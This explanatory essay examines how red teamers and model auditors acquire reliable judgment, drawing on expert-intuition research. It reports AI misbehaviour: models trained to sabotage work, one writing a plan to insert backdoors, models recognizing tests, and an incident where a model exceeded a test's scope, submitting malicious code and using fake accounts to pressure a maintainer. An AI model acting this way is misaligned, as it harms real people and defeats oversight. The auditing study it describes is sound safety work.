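# How human red teamers and model auditors acquire reliable judgment

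## What red teamers and auditors judge, and what reliable means

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The name comes from war games such as *Kriegsspiel*, adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s, and it spread among AI developers after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces this history and gives a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, typically in a controlled environment and together with the developer.

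A red teamer deliberately tries to make an AI system behave unsafely in order to find its weaknesses. A model auditor investigates whether an AI model has undesired behaviors or aims and reports a verdict. One person may do both jobs, but a red teamer produces examples of failure, while an auditor has to judge the model as a whole, even after finding no examples.

"Audit" also has a wider meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as rigorous third-party verification of AI developers' safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. Such an audit covers a company's information security and decision-making as well as its models. Intuition probably matters most in the narrower task, where a person examines one model and many transcripts.

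### The work in 2026

AI models now do much of the probing and scoring. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined 23 red-teaming tools and related resources. Eighteen of them could run tests directly against a target model. More than half of those 18 used an AI model to score the target's responses, and none explicitly supported scoring by people.

An exercise at the AI company Anthropic shows in some detail how the work is divided. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a light version of the audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model. In this blind auditing game, auditors investigated five models without knowing which ones the organizers had trained to misbehave. Three of the models had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking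 code, and had not been trained to hide it.

The audit began with an automated auditor, an AI agent that probes another model, scores the transcripts and writes a report. From about 700 seed instructions, it produced about 2,100 transcripts, each recording what the tested model wrote and did in a session. It scored each transcript on dimensions such as unprompted sabotage and averaged the scores for each model. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

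Bowman judged all five models correctly. The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the right transcripts from the other two individually, but many of the thousands of transcripts showed more general erratic misbehavior, so those flags didn't stand out in the averages. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those with high scores for bizarre behavior.

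So the person's part of the work was to pick transcripts, read them and reach a verdict. People also choose which kinds of failure to look for. CSET (2024) observed after that year's DEF CON, a hacker conference with a large red-teaming event, that no automation framework can make that choice for its users. People also check automated scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for methods that align automated work with human expertise. Evaluators who follow this advice treat human judgment as the standard, so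 any errors people make carry over into the scores.

### Four judgments

A person who says that a model "looks unsafe" may be judging how to elicit a failure, whether a given output is a failure, how severe the failure is, or whether the model will misbehave once deployed.

Eliciting a failure takes a sense of where a model is weak and of what wording or situation will expose the weakness. In the exercise at Anthropic, Bowman missed one attack that worked. When one saboteur had to continue a text outside its usual assistant role, starting from the words "The next time I'm deployed," it wrote a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Bowman still reached the right verdict, so an auditor can judge a model correctly despite failing to elicit some of its bad behavior.

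Whether an output is a failure depends on what the system is for. CSET recommends that a team begin with a threat model that describes the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might do harm. In one of its examples, a general chatbot fails when it gives legal advice, because users with no legal background may act on a mistake. The same advice might be fine in a research tool for lawyers. The organizers at DEF CON 2024 defined a flaw as behavior that significantly violated the model card, the document that describes how the model should behave, and required participants to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. Judges still spent the whole weekend reviewing every report by hand. Two equally skilled people may therefore disagree about an output because they apply different standards, and nobody can measure their accuracy until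 they agree on one.

Auditors need to rate severity separately, because an auditor who cannot tell subtle flaws from clear signs of sabotage will mistake a careless model for a hostile one. Treutlein and colleagues had an AI model grade responses in two ways, once for any flaw that could hint at sabotage and once for clear signals, such as destructive actions that no mistake could explain. The benign models had some subtle flaws but never showed the clear signals.

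Auditors who judge how a model will behave once deployed are making a forecast, and test results only partly carry over to deployment. One reason is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognizes it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage of research in three Anthropic models from 2025, but cautioned that its safety-relevant scenarios were still somewhat recognizable to the models as tests. The evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how much the company's alignment assessment would catch. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results and that the assessment had missed some low-severity misbehavior.

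Each kind of judgment is checked differently. An attacker can see right away whether an attack worked. Judgments about whether something is a failure, and how severe it is, are right or wrong only relative to a written standard. A forecast about deployment can't be checked until the model is deployed, and may never be checked if the model misbehaves and nobody notices.

### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

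"Reliable" here means accurate, consistent and calibrated, all of which can be measured. A judge is accurate if their verdicts match the truth. A judge is consistent if they give the same case the same verdict on another day, and a group is consistent if its members agree on the verdict. A judge is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often their claims prove true. Measuring accuracy and calibration requires ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the person judging. The usual measures come from outside AI, mostly from medical testing and weather forecasting, but they apply equally well here because they are only arithmetic.

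Suppose an auditor reads ten transcripts, two of which are unsafe. The auditor gives each one a credence, the probability that it is unsafe, and flags any above 50%.

| Transcript | Truth | Credence | Flagged | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| B | unsafe | 30% | no | 0.49 |
| C, D | harmless | 60% each | yes | 0.36 each |
| E to J | harmless | 10% each | no | 0.01 each |

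The base rate, the share of all cases that are truly unsafe, is 2 in 10, or 20%. Sensitivity, the share of truly unsafe cases that the judge flags, is 1 in 2, or 50%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the judge flags, is 2 in 8, or 25%.

When most cases are harmless, the percentage of correct verdicts is a poor summary, and one needs both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Seven of the ten verdicts here are right, but a person who flagged nothing would get eight right with a sensitivity of zero.

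The Brier score grades the credences themselves. It is the average squared gap between credence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for unsafe and 0 for harmless:

$$\frac{0.01 + 0.49 + 2(0.36) + 6(0.01)}{10} = 0.128$$

A perfect score is zero. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and saying the base rate of 20% every time scores 0.16, so the auditor's credences carry some information beyond the base rate. More than half of the auditor's penalty comes from the two false alarms.

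Calibration is a narrower measure than the Brier score. The auditor's ten credences add up to 3, so the auditor in effect expected three unsafe transcripts, but there were two. Someone who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated on this set, but their credences don't help distinguish transcript A from transcript J.

A second auditor flags B, C and D, and their sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same as the first auditor's. The two auditors agree on eight of the ten transcripts but disagree on both unsafe ones. The eight include both false alarms, so high agreement can come from shared mistakes.

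Ten transcripts are enough to show how the arithmetic works, but far too few to grade a person. With two unsafe cases, sensitivity can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

### Reputation, years and successful attacks

Organizations mostly choose testers on other grounds. CSET lists education, career experience, research impact and community reputation as the signals available to someone recruiting a red team, and calls them noisy. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, which draws on conversations with practitioners, describes a field that relies on reputation and personal networks, where a large company that needs an evaluation calls one of a few well-known evaluators. Shea Brown, founder of the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot tell from outside who can do the work. This evidence is testimony rather than measurement, but the arithmetic above gives reason to believe it.

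Catching transcript A makes a good story and may earn the first auditor in the table a reputation. Nobody learns of the miss on B unless someone else finds it, and the false alarms on C and D take up an afternoon of colleagues' time but seldom appear on a résumé. A reputation based on known catches therefore mostly reflects the top row of the table.

A person sees more cases the longer they do the job, but those cases improve their judgment only if the cases contain usable cues and the person later learns the correct answers.

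A record of successful attacks shows that each attack worked, but it isn't enough to calculate the attacker's sensitivity or false-positive rate. Sensitivity depends on how many flaws there were to find, and the false-positive rate depends on how many harmless cases the attacker called unsafe. Fifty successes against a weak model may also take less skill than one against a strong model. The record covers only elicitation, and a gifted attacker may be poor at judging severity or forecasting. None of these credentials involves judging the same case twice or stating a credence, so they don't test consistency or calibration.

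### Standards and certificates

CSET finds that practice varies widely between organizations, with few established standards. Majumdar and colleagues report no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria, and *Going pro* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) describes AI assurance more broadly as fragmented and largely ad hoc. People also disagree about what "AI red-teaming" means. At DEF CON 2024, CSET found that the term had mostly come to mean adversarial prompting, while people from computer security still took it to mean breaking into networks. The two kinds of testing require different expertise, so a single mark of competence is hard to define.

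Demand for independent audits is growing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress proposed in July 2026, would set national standards for independent audits of advanced AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology surveyed such plans in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) and warned that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

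The standards so far mostly concern procedure:

- The international standards bodies ISO/IEC listed a specification on AI red teaming as an approved work item in April 2025. Its scope is guidance for conducting assessments. An ISO/IEC working group has also drafted a companion on assessing the quality of text-generating systems, with red teaming among the methods.
- AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, deals with matters such as auditors' independence, conflicts of interest and freedom to choose their methods.
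- The International Network's guide leaves out red teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, and the interpretation of results. That excludes most of what a red teamer or auditor has to judge.

There is no agreed standard of competence. Brundage and colleagues write that no universally accepted or sufficiently granular criteria exist for auditing frontier systems, and they propose accrediting auditors. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that the quality of existing certificates was hard to judge and that none came from an organization accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The government planned to develop a skills framework first and a certification scheme later.

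Several companies and associations sell certificates in AI auditing and red teaming. The exam in ISACA's *Advanced in AI Audit Exam Candidate Guide* (2025), for people who already hold an audit qualification, has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. The questions have known answers, but choosing among listed answers is a different task from noticing a problem in a transcript. Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) announces a seven-day practical exam in a simulated company. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)* offers a 24-hour practical exam on attacks that hijack a model or get past its safeguards, and on defenses against them. Neither vendor mentions penalizing false alarms or scoring candidates' confidence.

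The AI Red Teamer exam from the security training company OffSec is the closest thing to a test on cases with known answers. Candidates get 24 hours in a network of ten machines. Eight of the machines are worth 100 points in total, and candidates need 75 to pass. The examiners know where the weaknesses are, so the score is a rough measure of sensitivity. The other two machines are deliberately secure and could be used to measure a false-positive rate, but they carry no points, and the scoring doesn't account for false alarms or calibration. This omission matters little in a break-in, because candidates prove a weakness by exploiting it and can't do that on a secure machine. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden aim often has no comparable proof, so a false alarm can go uncorrected.

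None of these certificates or standards fully tests accuracy on known cases, because a full test would include harmless cases and count false alarms against the judge. The exercise at Anthropic did include harmless cases. Bowman assigned each saboteur a probability of more than 97% of being one, and each benign model less than 50%, for a Brier score of about 0.10 at worst. Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly only once in 32 tries. This is direct evidence of accurate judgment, but it comes from one auditor judging five models, and the saboteurs had never learned to hide.

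## When expert intuition can be trusted

Bowman's success doesn't show whether other auditors would judge as accurately, or whether Bowman would do as well on another kind of question. Psychologists have faced the same problem in other professions since at least the 1950s, and for decades they were split into two camps with opposite attitudes to experts. They studied firefighters, nurses, clinicians and chess players, so applying their findings to people who test AI models is an inference.

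### Fire commanders and nurses

The camp that admires experts calls its approach naturalistic decision making, because it studies experienced people doing their own jobs. In its founding study, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) investigated how commanders at a fire can choose well without time to weigh options. They interviewed 26 firefighters, with an average of 23 years' experience, about a difficult incident each had handled. For each of 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently, they asked what the options had been.

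At more than 80% of the decision points, the commander had recognized the situation as a familiar type and taken the action that went with it. The researchers had expected commanders to narrow the choice to two options and compare them, but they found signs of comparison at fewer than 12% of the points. In an account published by the USDA Forest Service, Gary Klein recalled that about 80% of the decisions took less than a minute, and that the commanders said they had never made any decisions and thought they were just following procedures.

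These were recollections, and people are often wrong about how their own minds work. The interviewers tried to guard against hearing what they hoped to hear by first asking questions meant to bring out deliberate comparison, and accepting another description only when that failed. A bigger limitation is that the study was meant to describe how commanders decide, so it provides little evidence about how often they decide correctly.

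The judgments of nurses in neonatal intensive care could be checked against later blood tests. Some nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. This is tacit knowledge, which a person uses without being able to state it. Researchers questioned the nurses about particular infants and identified a range of cues, which are observable features that carry information about what is being judged. Some of the cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The cues later became the basis of a course for new nurses.

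### Clinicians and formulas

The skeptical camp studies heuristics and biases, which are mental shortcuts and the systematic errors they cause. It goes back to a 1954 book in which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A later review of 136 such comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, found that the formulas were more accurate in 63 and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

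Daniel Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955 while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After each assessment, he was convinced he knew how the candidate would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt just as sure about each candidate, an effect he named the illusion of validity.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed that a formula that imitates a judge can be more accurate than the judge. Goldberg used data from Meehl, who had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as either psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of 11 test scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. The formulas contained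 no information about the patients' diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 matched those diagnoses better than the psychologist they imitated.

The reason lies in an equation that splits a judge's accuracy, $r_{judge}$, into parts:

$$r_{judge} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{formula} = G R_e$$

These are all correlations, so 1 is perfect. The values in brackets are averages over the 29 psychologists, except $R_e$, which doesn't depend on the judge.

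- $R_e$ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses (0.46).
- $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's own ratings (0.77).
- $G$ is how closely the judge's weighted sum agrees with the best one (0.68).
- $C$ is how far the judge is right where the judge departs from a weighted sum (0.08).

The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The judge gets only 77% of that, which is 0.24, plus about 0.05 for insights that no weighted sum can capture. The total of 0.29 is close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. The typical psychologist's departures from a steady policy therefore reduced accuracy more than they improved it. Unlike a formula, people give different answers to the same case on different days because they are tired, bored or distracted.

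Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removed most of this noise. The average had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical formula, and fitting a formula to the average didn't improve it.

Noise may not fully explain why a formula outperforms the judge it imitates. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even weighted sums with random weights do better than judges. If so, the formula's success is weak evidence that the judge had a sound way of weighing the cues but applied it inconsistently, since almost any consistent way of adding up relevant cues might have done as well.

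Goldberg's task also suited formulas because someone had already reduced each patient to 11 numbers. An auditor who opens a transcript must first notice what matters in it. Goldberg thought people should do this part of the work. He wrote that where the outcomes are known, the proper role of the human is to discover new cues and better procedures for combining them.

### One option, then a check

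Kahneman and Klein spent about six years trying to settle their differences, and published the result as *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Part of their disagreement was about standards. Klein's camp compares a professional with the best people in the same profession, and Kahneman's with the best available formula. An experienced clinician can easily outperform a novice and still do worse than the formula, so both camps' findings can be true.

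They also agreed on a definition of intuition, which they took from Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters. In this definition, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. Simon and a colleague estimated that a chess master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Larrick and Feiler (2015) recount in *Expertise in Decision Making* that masters who glance at a position from a real game can recall it much better than novices can, but that this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. So masters have a store of meaningful positions rather than a better memory in general.

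In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, the cues a fire commander notices bring a familiar pattern to mind, and with it one plausible course of action. The commander imagines carrying it out in this particular building and looks for the point where it would go wrong. If nothing would, the commander gives the order. If there is a flaw, the commander changes the plan to fix it, and turns to the next most plausible option only when no fix works. *Expert decision-making in clinicians* describes the same division between intuition and deliberate thought among specialists in urgent care, who arrive at a solution quickly and then check it by analysis.

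An auditor might work in a similar way. Suppose that before it edits a file, a model checks whether anyone is logging its commands, and this reminds the auditor of earlier cases of concealment. The resemblance alone doesn't show that the model is hiding something, so the auditor considers what else the transcript should contain if it were, and reads on to look for it.

### The two conditions

If intuition is recognition, it can go wrong because the cue may be unrelated to the truth, or because the person may never have learned what the cue means. Kahneman and Klein therefore hold that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment contains valid cues and the expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn them.

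The validity of an environment is how well its cues predict the truth about it. A burning building probably gives signs that it is about to collapse, and a sick infant gives signs of infection, even if nobody can list them yet. But if public information could show that a stock's price was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up, so no amount of experience can teach a trader to find signs of a coming rise in that information.

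An environment can have high validity even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment despite the large role of chance, because skilled players can recognize good bets and will win more often over time. Validity is much lower for most psychological forecasts. In Goldberg's data, even the best weighted sum of the scores had a correlation of only 0.46 with the diagnoses, so the scores held little information for any judge to use.

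*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) analyzed temperature and precipitation forecasts, which were highly accurate. The differences between the two tasks were much greater than the differences between forecasters, and a task's predictability was an excellent guide to how accurate its forecasts would be. For deciding whether to believe a forecast, it was therefore more useful to know what was being forecast than who had made it.

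The amount of practice the second condition requires varies with the task. Chess masters may need 10,000 hours, but a child needs far less practice to tell dogs from cats. The practice must come with rapid, unequivocal feedback so that the person can connect the outcome with the cue. Kahneman later listed feedback as a separate condition. In ThinkAdvisor's *Daniel Kahneman* (2018), he names three conditions: regularity, a lot of practice, and knowing almost immediately whether you were right.

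### Why certainty shows so little

According to Kahneman and Klein, experts can't tell by feel which of their intuitions came from skill, because a lucky guess, a crude shortcut and a skilled recognition all come to mind as a single answer that seems right.

A well-known puzzle shows how convincing a wrong answer can be. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat's price is $1 higher than the ball's. Asked for the price of the ball, most people immediately think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. A few seconds of arithmetic would reveal the mistake, yet about half of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, as did up to 90% at less selective universities.

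People's confidence depends largely on whether the evidence fits together, and much less on how good it is, so flimsy but repetitive evidence makes them too sure. An auditor who reads five transcripts in which a model avoids the same question may feel that the case is strong. If all five came from one seed instruction, they may amount to little more than one piece of evidence, and their agreement is no reason for extra confidence. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

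Kahneman and Klein take one kind of feeling seriously. They regard an expert's ability to sense that a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise. Some physicians, for example, are good at recognizing when a patient's symptoms don't fit any diagnosis they know, and then start a deliberate search. So "something is off in this transcript," from a person who has read many ordinary ones, probably deserves more weight than "I'm certain this model is deceptive." The feeling is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't indicate what the investigation will find.

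### When feedback misleads

In the early 20th century, a physician in a New York hospital was famous for predicting typhoid fever before its symptoms were clear. The physician examined patients by feeling their tongues, and the predictions were always right because the physician didn't wash between patients and was giving them the disease.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce the idea of a wicked environment, where feedback is missing, delayed or misleading, so experience teaches the wrong lessons. The physician in the typhoid case received plenty of clear feedback, so checking only whether feedback existed would not have revealed the problem.

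*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting where a person learns with the setting where they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. The paper's main example is a manager who hires people by their test scores. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the people hired get excellent mentors, their success is partly due to the mentoring, and the test looks better than it is. Later the local university may lower its standards, so that the manager is judging a different group of applicants without knowing it.

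Auditors could face all three problems. If a developer holds back a model because an auditor distrusts it, nobody finds out how the model would have behaved in use. If the developer retrains it instead, the auditor's prediction applies to a model that no longer exists. And an auditor who has learned from models under test has to predict how models will behave in deployment, which may be different. More experience won't necessarily help, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't remove a systematic mismatch.

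### Professions on both lists

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argues that the two camps had such different impressions of experts because they had studied different fields. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while researchers who admired experts had looked at fields like physics, where the things being judged don't change.

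Shanteau found evidence of real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The successful professions tended to have predictable outcomes, good feedback and repetitive tasks, and to judge things rather than behavior.

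By that last standard, a model auditor's job is mixed. A transcript is a fixed text that the auditor can reread, much as a photo interpreter can go back to a photograph. But the auditor often has to judge what the model is trying to do and how it will behave later, which is closer to the work of a psychiatrist or an intelligence analyst.

Nurses, physicians and financial auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. A financial auditor may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at recognizing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

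Skill can fail to carry over even when the logic of the task stays the same. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) gave experts a task that was logically identical to one they were good at but set in a different context. Their performance fell sharply without the familiar cues, because they had learned to respond to those cues and mostly hadn't learned the underlying principle. Larrick and Feiler describe a related effect in dermatology, where experienced doctors diagnosed skin conditions less accurately when they had to work from an accurate written list of a photograph's features than when they examined the photograph in their usual way. Doctors still in training, however, did better if they read the list before looking at the photograph.

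People seldom notice where their skill ends. Kahneman's examples are professionals such as financial analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term questions about a company but very little on long-term ones. The confidence they earn on the short-term questions carries over to the long-term ones. Klein finds less of this overconfidence among engineers and weather forecasters, who tend to refuse questions outside their field, perhaps because their errors are obvious and have direct consequences.

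### The four judgments compared

Because expertise is fractionated, each of the four judgments that red teamers and auditors make needs its own assessment. The entries in the table are inferences from the two conditions and from how the work is organized, not measurements.

| Judgment | Valid cues? (inferred) | Practice with feedback? (inferred) | Trust in an experienced person's hunch (inferred) |
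|---|---|---|---|
| How to elicit a failure | Probably, as long as a model responds to similar attacks in similar ways | Plentiful; an attack that works shows it at once, but a failed one leaves open whether another would work | Fairly high for "this will work," low for "nothing will work" |
| Whether an output is a failure | Yes, mostly in the output itself, if a written standard is clear | Quick if somebody checks verdicts against the standard; otherwise only colleagues' opinions | High for clear standards, lower for vague ones |
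| How severe a failure is | Partly; carelessness and sabotage can look alike in one transcript | Sparse, because few failures lead to harm that anyone traces back | Moderate at best |
| Whether the model will misbehave once deployed | Uncertain, and weaker if the model recognizes tests | Late and partial; models held back give none, and misbehavior that nobody notices counts as good behavior | Low without other evidence |

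Red teamers learn to elicit forbidden outputs under conditions closest to those in which chess players and firefighters learn, because they can make hundreds of attempts in a week. Predicting how a model will behave once deployed is more like long-term forecasting in finance or politics. Whether AI models are regular enough to supply good cues is an empirical question, and the answer could increase or reduce the trust that intuition deserves in any of these tasks.

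The table also suggests that overconfidence is most likely when an organization asks someone who breaks models every day whether a model is safe to release. That person regularly has clear successes in attacking models but has hardly practiced forecasting their safety. Because both tasks involve the same model, confidence gained from attacking it can easily carry over to the forecast.

### What still divides the two camps

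In *Conversations With Kahneman*, written after Kahneman's death in 2024, Klein called the subtitle of their joint paper, "A failure to disagree," somewhat misleading because the two had disagreed all the time. They agreed on the two conditions for trusting expert intuition but had different hunches about how often professionals meet them.

In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman was much warier than Klein of intuition about problems that are unique or nearly so. Klein thought that most business decisions, though far from high-validity, have enough structure for an experienced person's intuition to be worth hearing. Kahneman wanted people to put off intuition until they had collected the information, so that an early impression wouldn't bias how they interpreted the rest. Klein worried that waiting can suppress insights along with errors, and believed that an early impression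 helps people decide which information is relevant.

Klein and Kahneman also disagreed about checklists. Klein liked them for repetitive work in predictable conditions, such as preparing a plane for takeoff, but thought that in ambiguous situations it takes expertise even to tell whether an item applies. Kahneman thought checklists were most useful in ambiguous situations, because they restrain overconfidence. An audit contains both kinds of work. A checklist can easily ensure that the auditor has read the highest-scoring transcripts, but deciding whether one of them shows deception is the kind of ambiguous step that Klein thought required expertise.

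The joint paper did not end the argument about formulas either. Kahneman and Klein agreed that formulas do better than people when cues are very weak, because formulas use them consistently, and when cues are so reliable that lapses of attention are the main source of error. Klein's camp stresses that a good formula needs the right list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that don't change. Auditors looking for hidden aims in a new model would struggle to supply these. Kahneman could fairly have answered that people need most of the same things in order to learn.

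Kahneman and Klein both recommended a quick exercise called a premortem, which Klein invented. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that the plan has failed badly, and each takes two minutes to write down why. This lets people who might hesitate to criticize the plan do so without seeming disloyal. An auditing team could do the same before it clears a model.

### Objections to the test

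The two-condition test can look circular. Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political events are unpredictable, largely on the evidence of a study by Philip Tetlock that took about fifteen years. In it, experienced experts predicted such events no better than newspaper readers did. If we can discover that an environment lacks valid cues only by watching experts fail in it, the test can explain their failure afterward but can't be used to predict it.

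The work on formulas gives a partial answer. With enough cases whose outcomes are known, a researcher can measure how well the cues predict those outcomes without asking any expert, as Goldberg did with the 11 test scores and as the weather study did in comparing tasks. The result is only a minimum estimate of how predictable the outcomes are, because an expert may be using cues that nobody has recorded, as the neonatal nurses were. The method also requires known outcomes, which auditors of deployed models lack.

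Tetlock's later work also casts some doubt on the verdict about politics. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament he helped lead, some volunteers predicted political events consistently well. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* combines lessons from that project with the two conditions. The tournament's results don't directly contradict Kahneman and Klein, whose claim concerned long-term forecasts, because most of its questions had answers within about a year. But they show that a whole subject such as politics is too broad a category for the test. Auditors may be able to learn to forecast what a model will do in next week's trial deployment even if they can't learn to forecast its behavior over the next two years.

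Another criticism is that the skeptics were too hard on mental shortcuts. Klein complained that Kahneman's camp dwelt on the disadvantages of shortcuts and gave little attention to their benefits. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that simple rules can be accurate when they suit their surroundings. The two camps disagree less on this point than they seem to. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had written from the beginning that heuristics are generally useful, and *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* recounts that Gigerenzer also describes expert intuition as specific to a domain and dependent on extensive training with feedback.

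Larrick and Feiler point to a gap in the second condition, which requires adequate practice. People who meet the same easy cases for years stop improving, even in a predictable field with good feedback. Kahneman and Klein acknowledged that motivation, talent and the type of practice affect how quickly people learn, but they didn't specify how much practice is adequate or what it should consist of. A red teamer who has broken a thousand weakly defended models could therefore satisfy both conditions and still be unprepared for a well-defended one.

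## Whether AI models give people cues they can learn

Practice can improve a red teamer's judgment only if AI models provide valid cues, which is Kahneman and Klein's first condition. The evidence on this comes from AI rather than from firefighting or medicine, but most of it measures how models behave or how well people judge articles and quiz answers. Very little measures how well auditors recognize an unsafe model.

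### Readers who recognize AI-written text

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that some people learn to recognize AI writing very well. The researchers hired nine people to judge whether English nonfiction articles were written by a human or an AI. Half of the full set of 300 articles came from American publications such as *National Geographic*, and for each of these an AI model wrote a counterpart with the same title and subtitle and a similar length. The readers rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained each verdict. Nobody told them which verdicts were wrong.

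Four of the readers never used chatbots or used them only for tasks other than writing. On the first 60 articles, they flagged 57% of the AI-written ones and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing. The other five often used chatbots for writing and editing. They flagged 93% of the AI-written articles and 4% of the human ones, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of all 300 articles. The first group was nearly as confident as the second, with an average rating of 4.0 compared with 4.4.

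The researchers found one excellent reader among their first five, then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. All four did about as well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But nine people is a small group, and people with a good ear for prose may be more likely to take up this kind of work.

The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. They noticed lists of exactly three things, quotations in which every expert talks the same way, and words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial." The inexperienced readers looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI and correct grammar as a sign of a human author, although people make more grammatical errors than models do.

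Even the best readers missed cues that were easy to count. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only one reader noticed the names.

Part of the skill may be tacit. Russell and Karpinska's team collected the readers' cues in a guidebook and had AI models use it to detect AI-written articles. The best version caught 78% of these articles overall, but only 3% of those written by another model that had been told to avoid the guidebook's cues. The five readers' majority vote caught all of those. The models dated from 2024, and a current one might apply the guidebook better.

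These readers got no feedback during the study, but they had probably received plenty before it. Someone who edits a chatbot's drafts every day always knows which text the chatbot wrote, so they see many examples with known answers. But using a model every day doesn't reveal whether it has a hidden aim. Style is also much easier to detect because it runs through every paragraph, whereas a model with an unsafe aim may write thousands of ordinary pages before the aim affects anything. Russell and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people can learn regularities in what models write, but only weak evidence that auditors can learn to recognize unsafe aims.

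### Failures that appear by chance

A model may respond to the same prompt differently each time, because it picks its words partly at random, whereas an article contains the same telltale words on every reading. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, a person who examined five new runs would have a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

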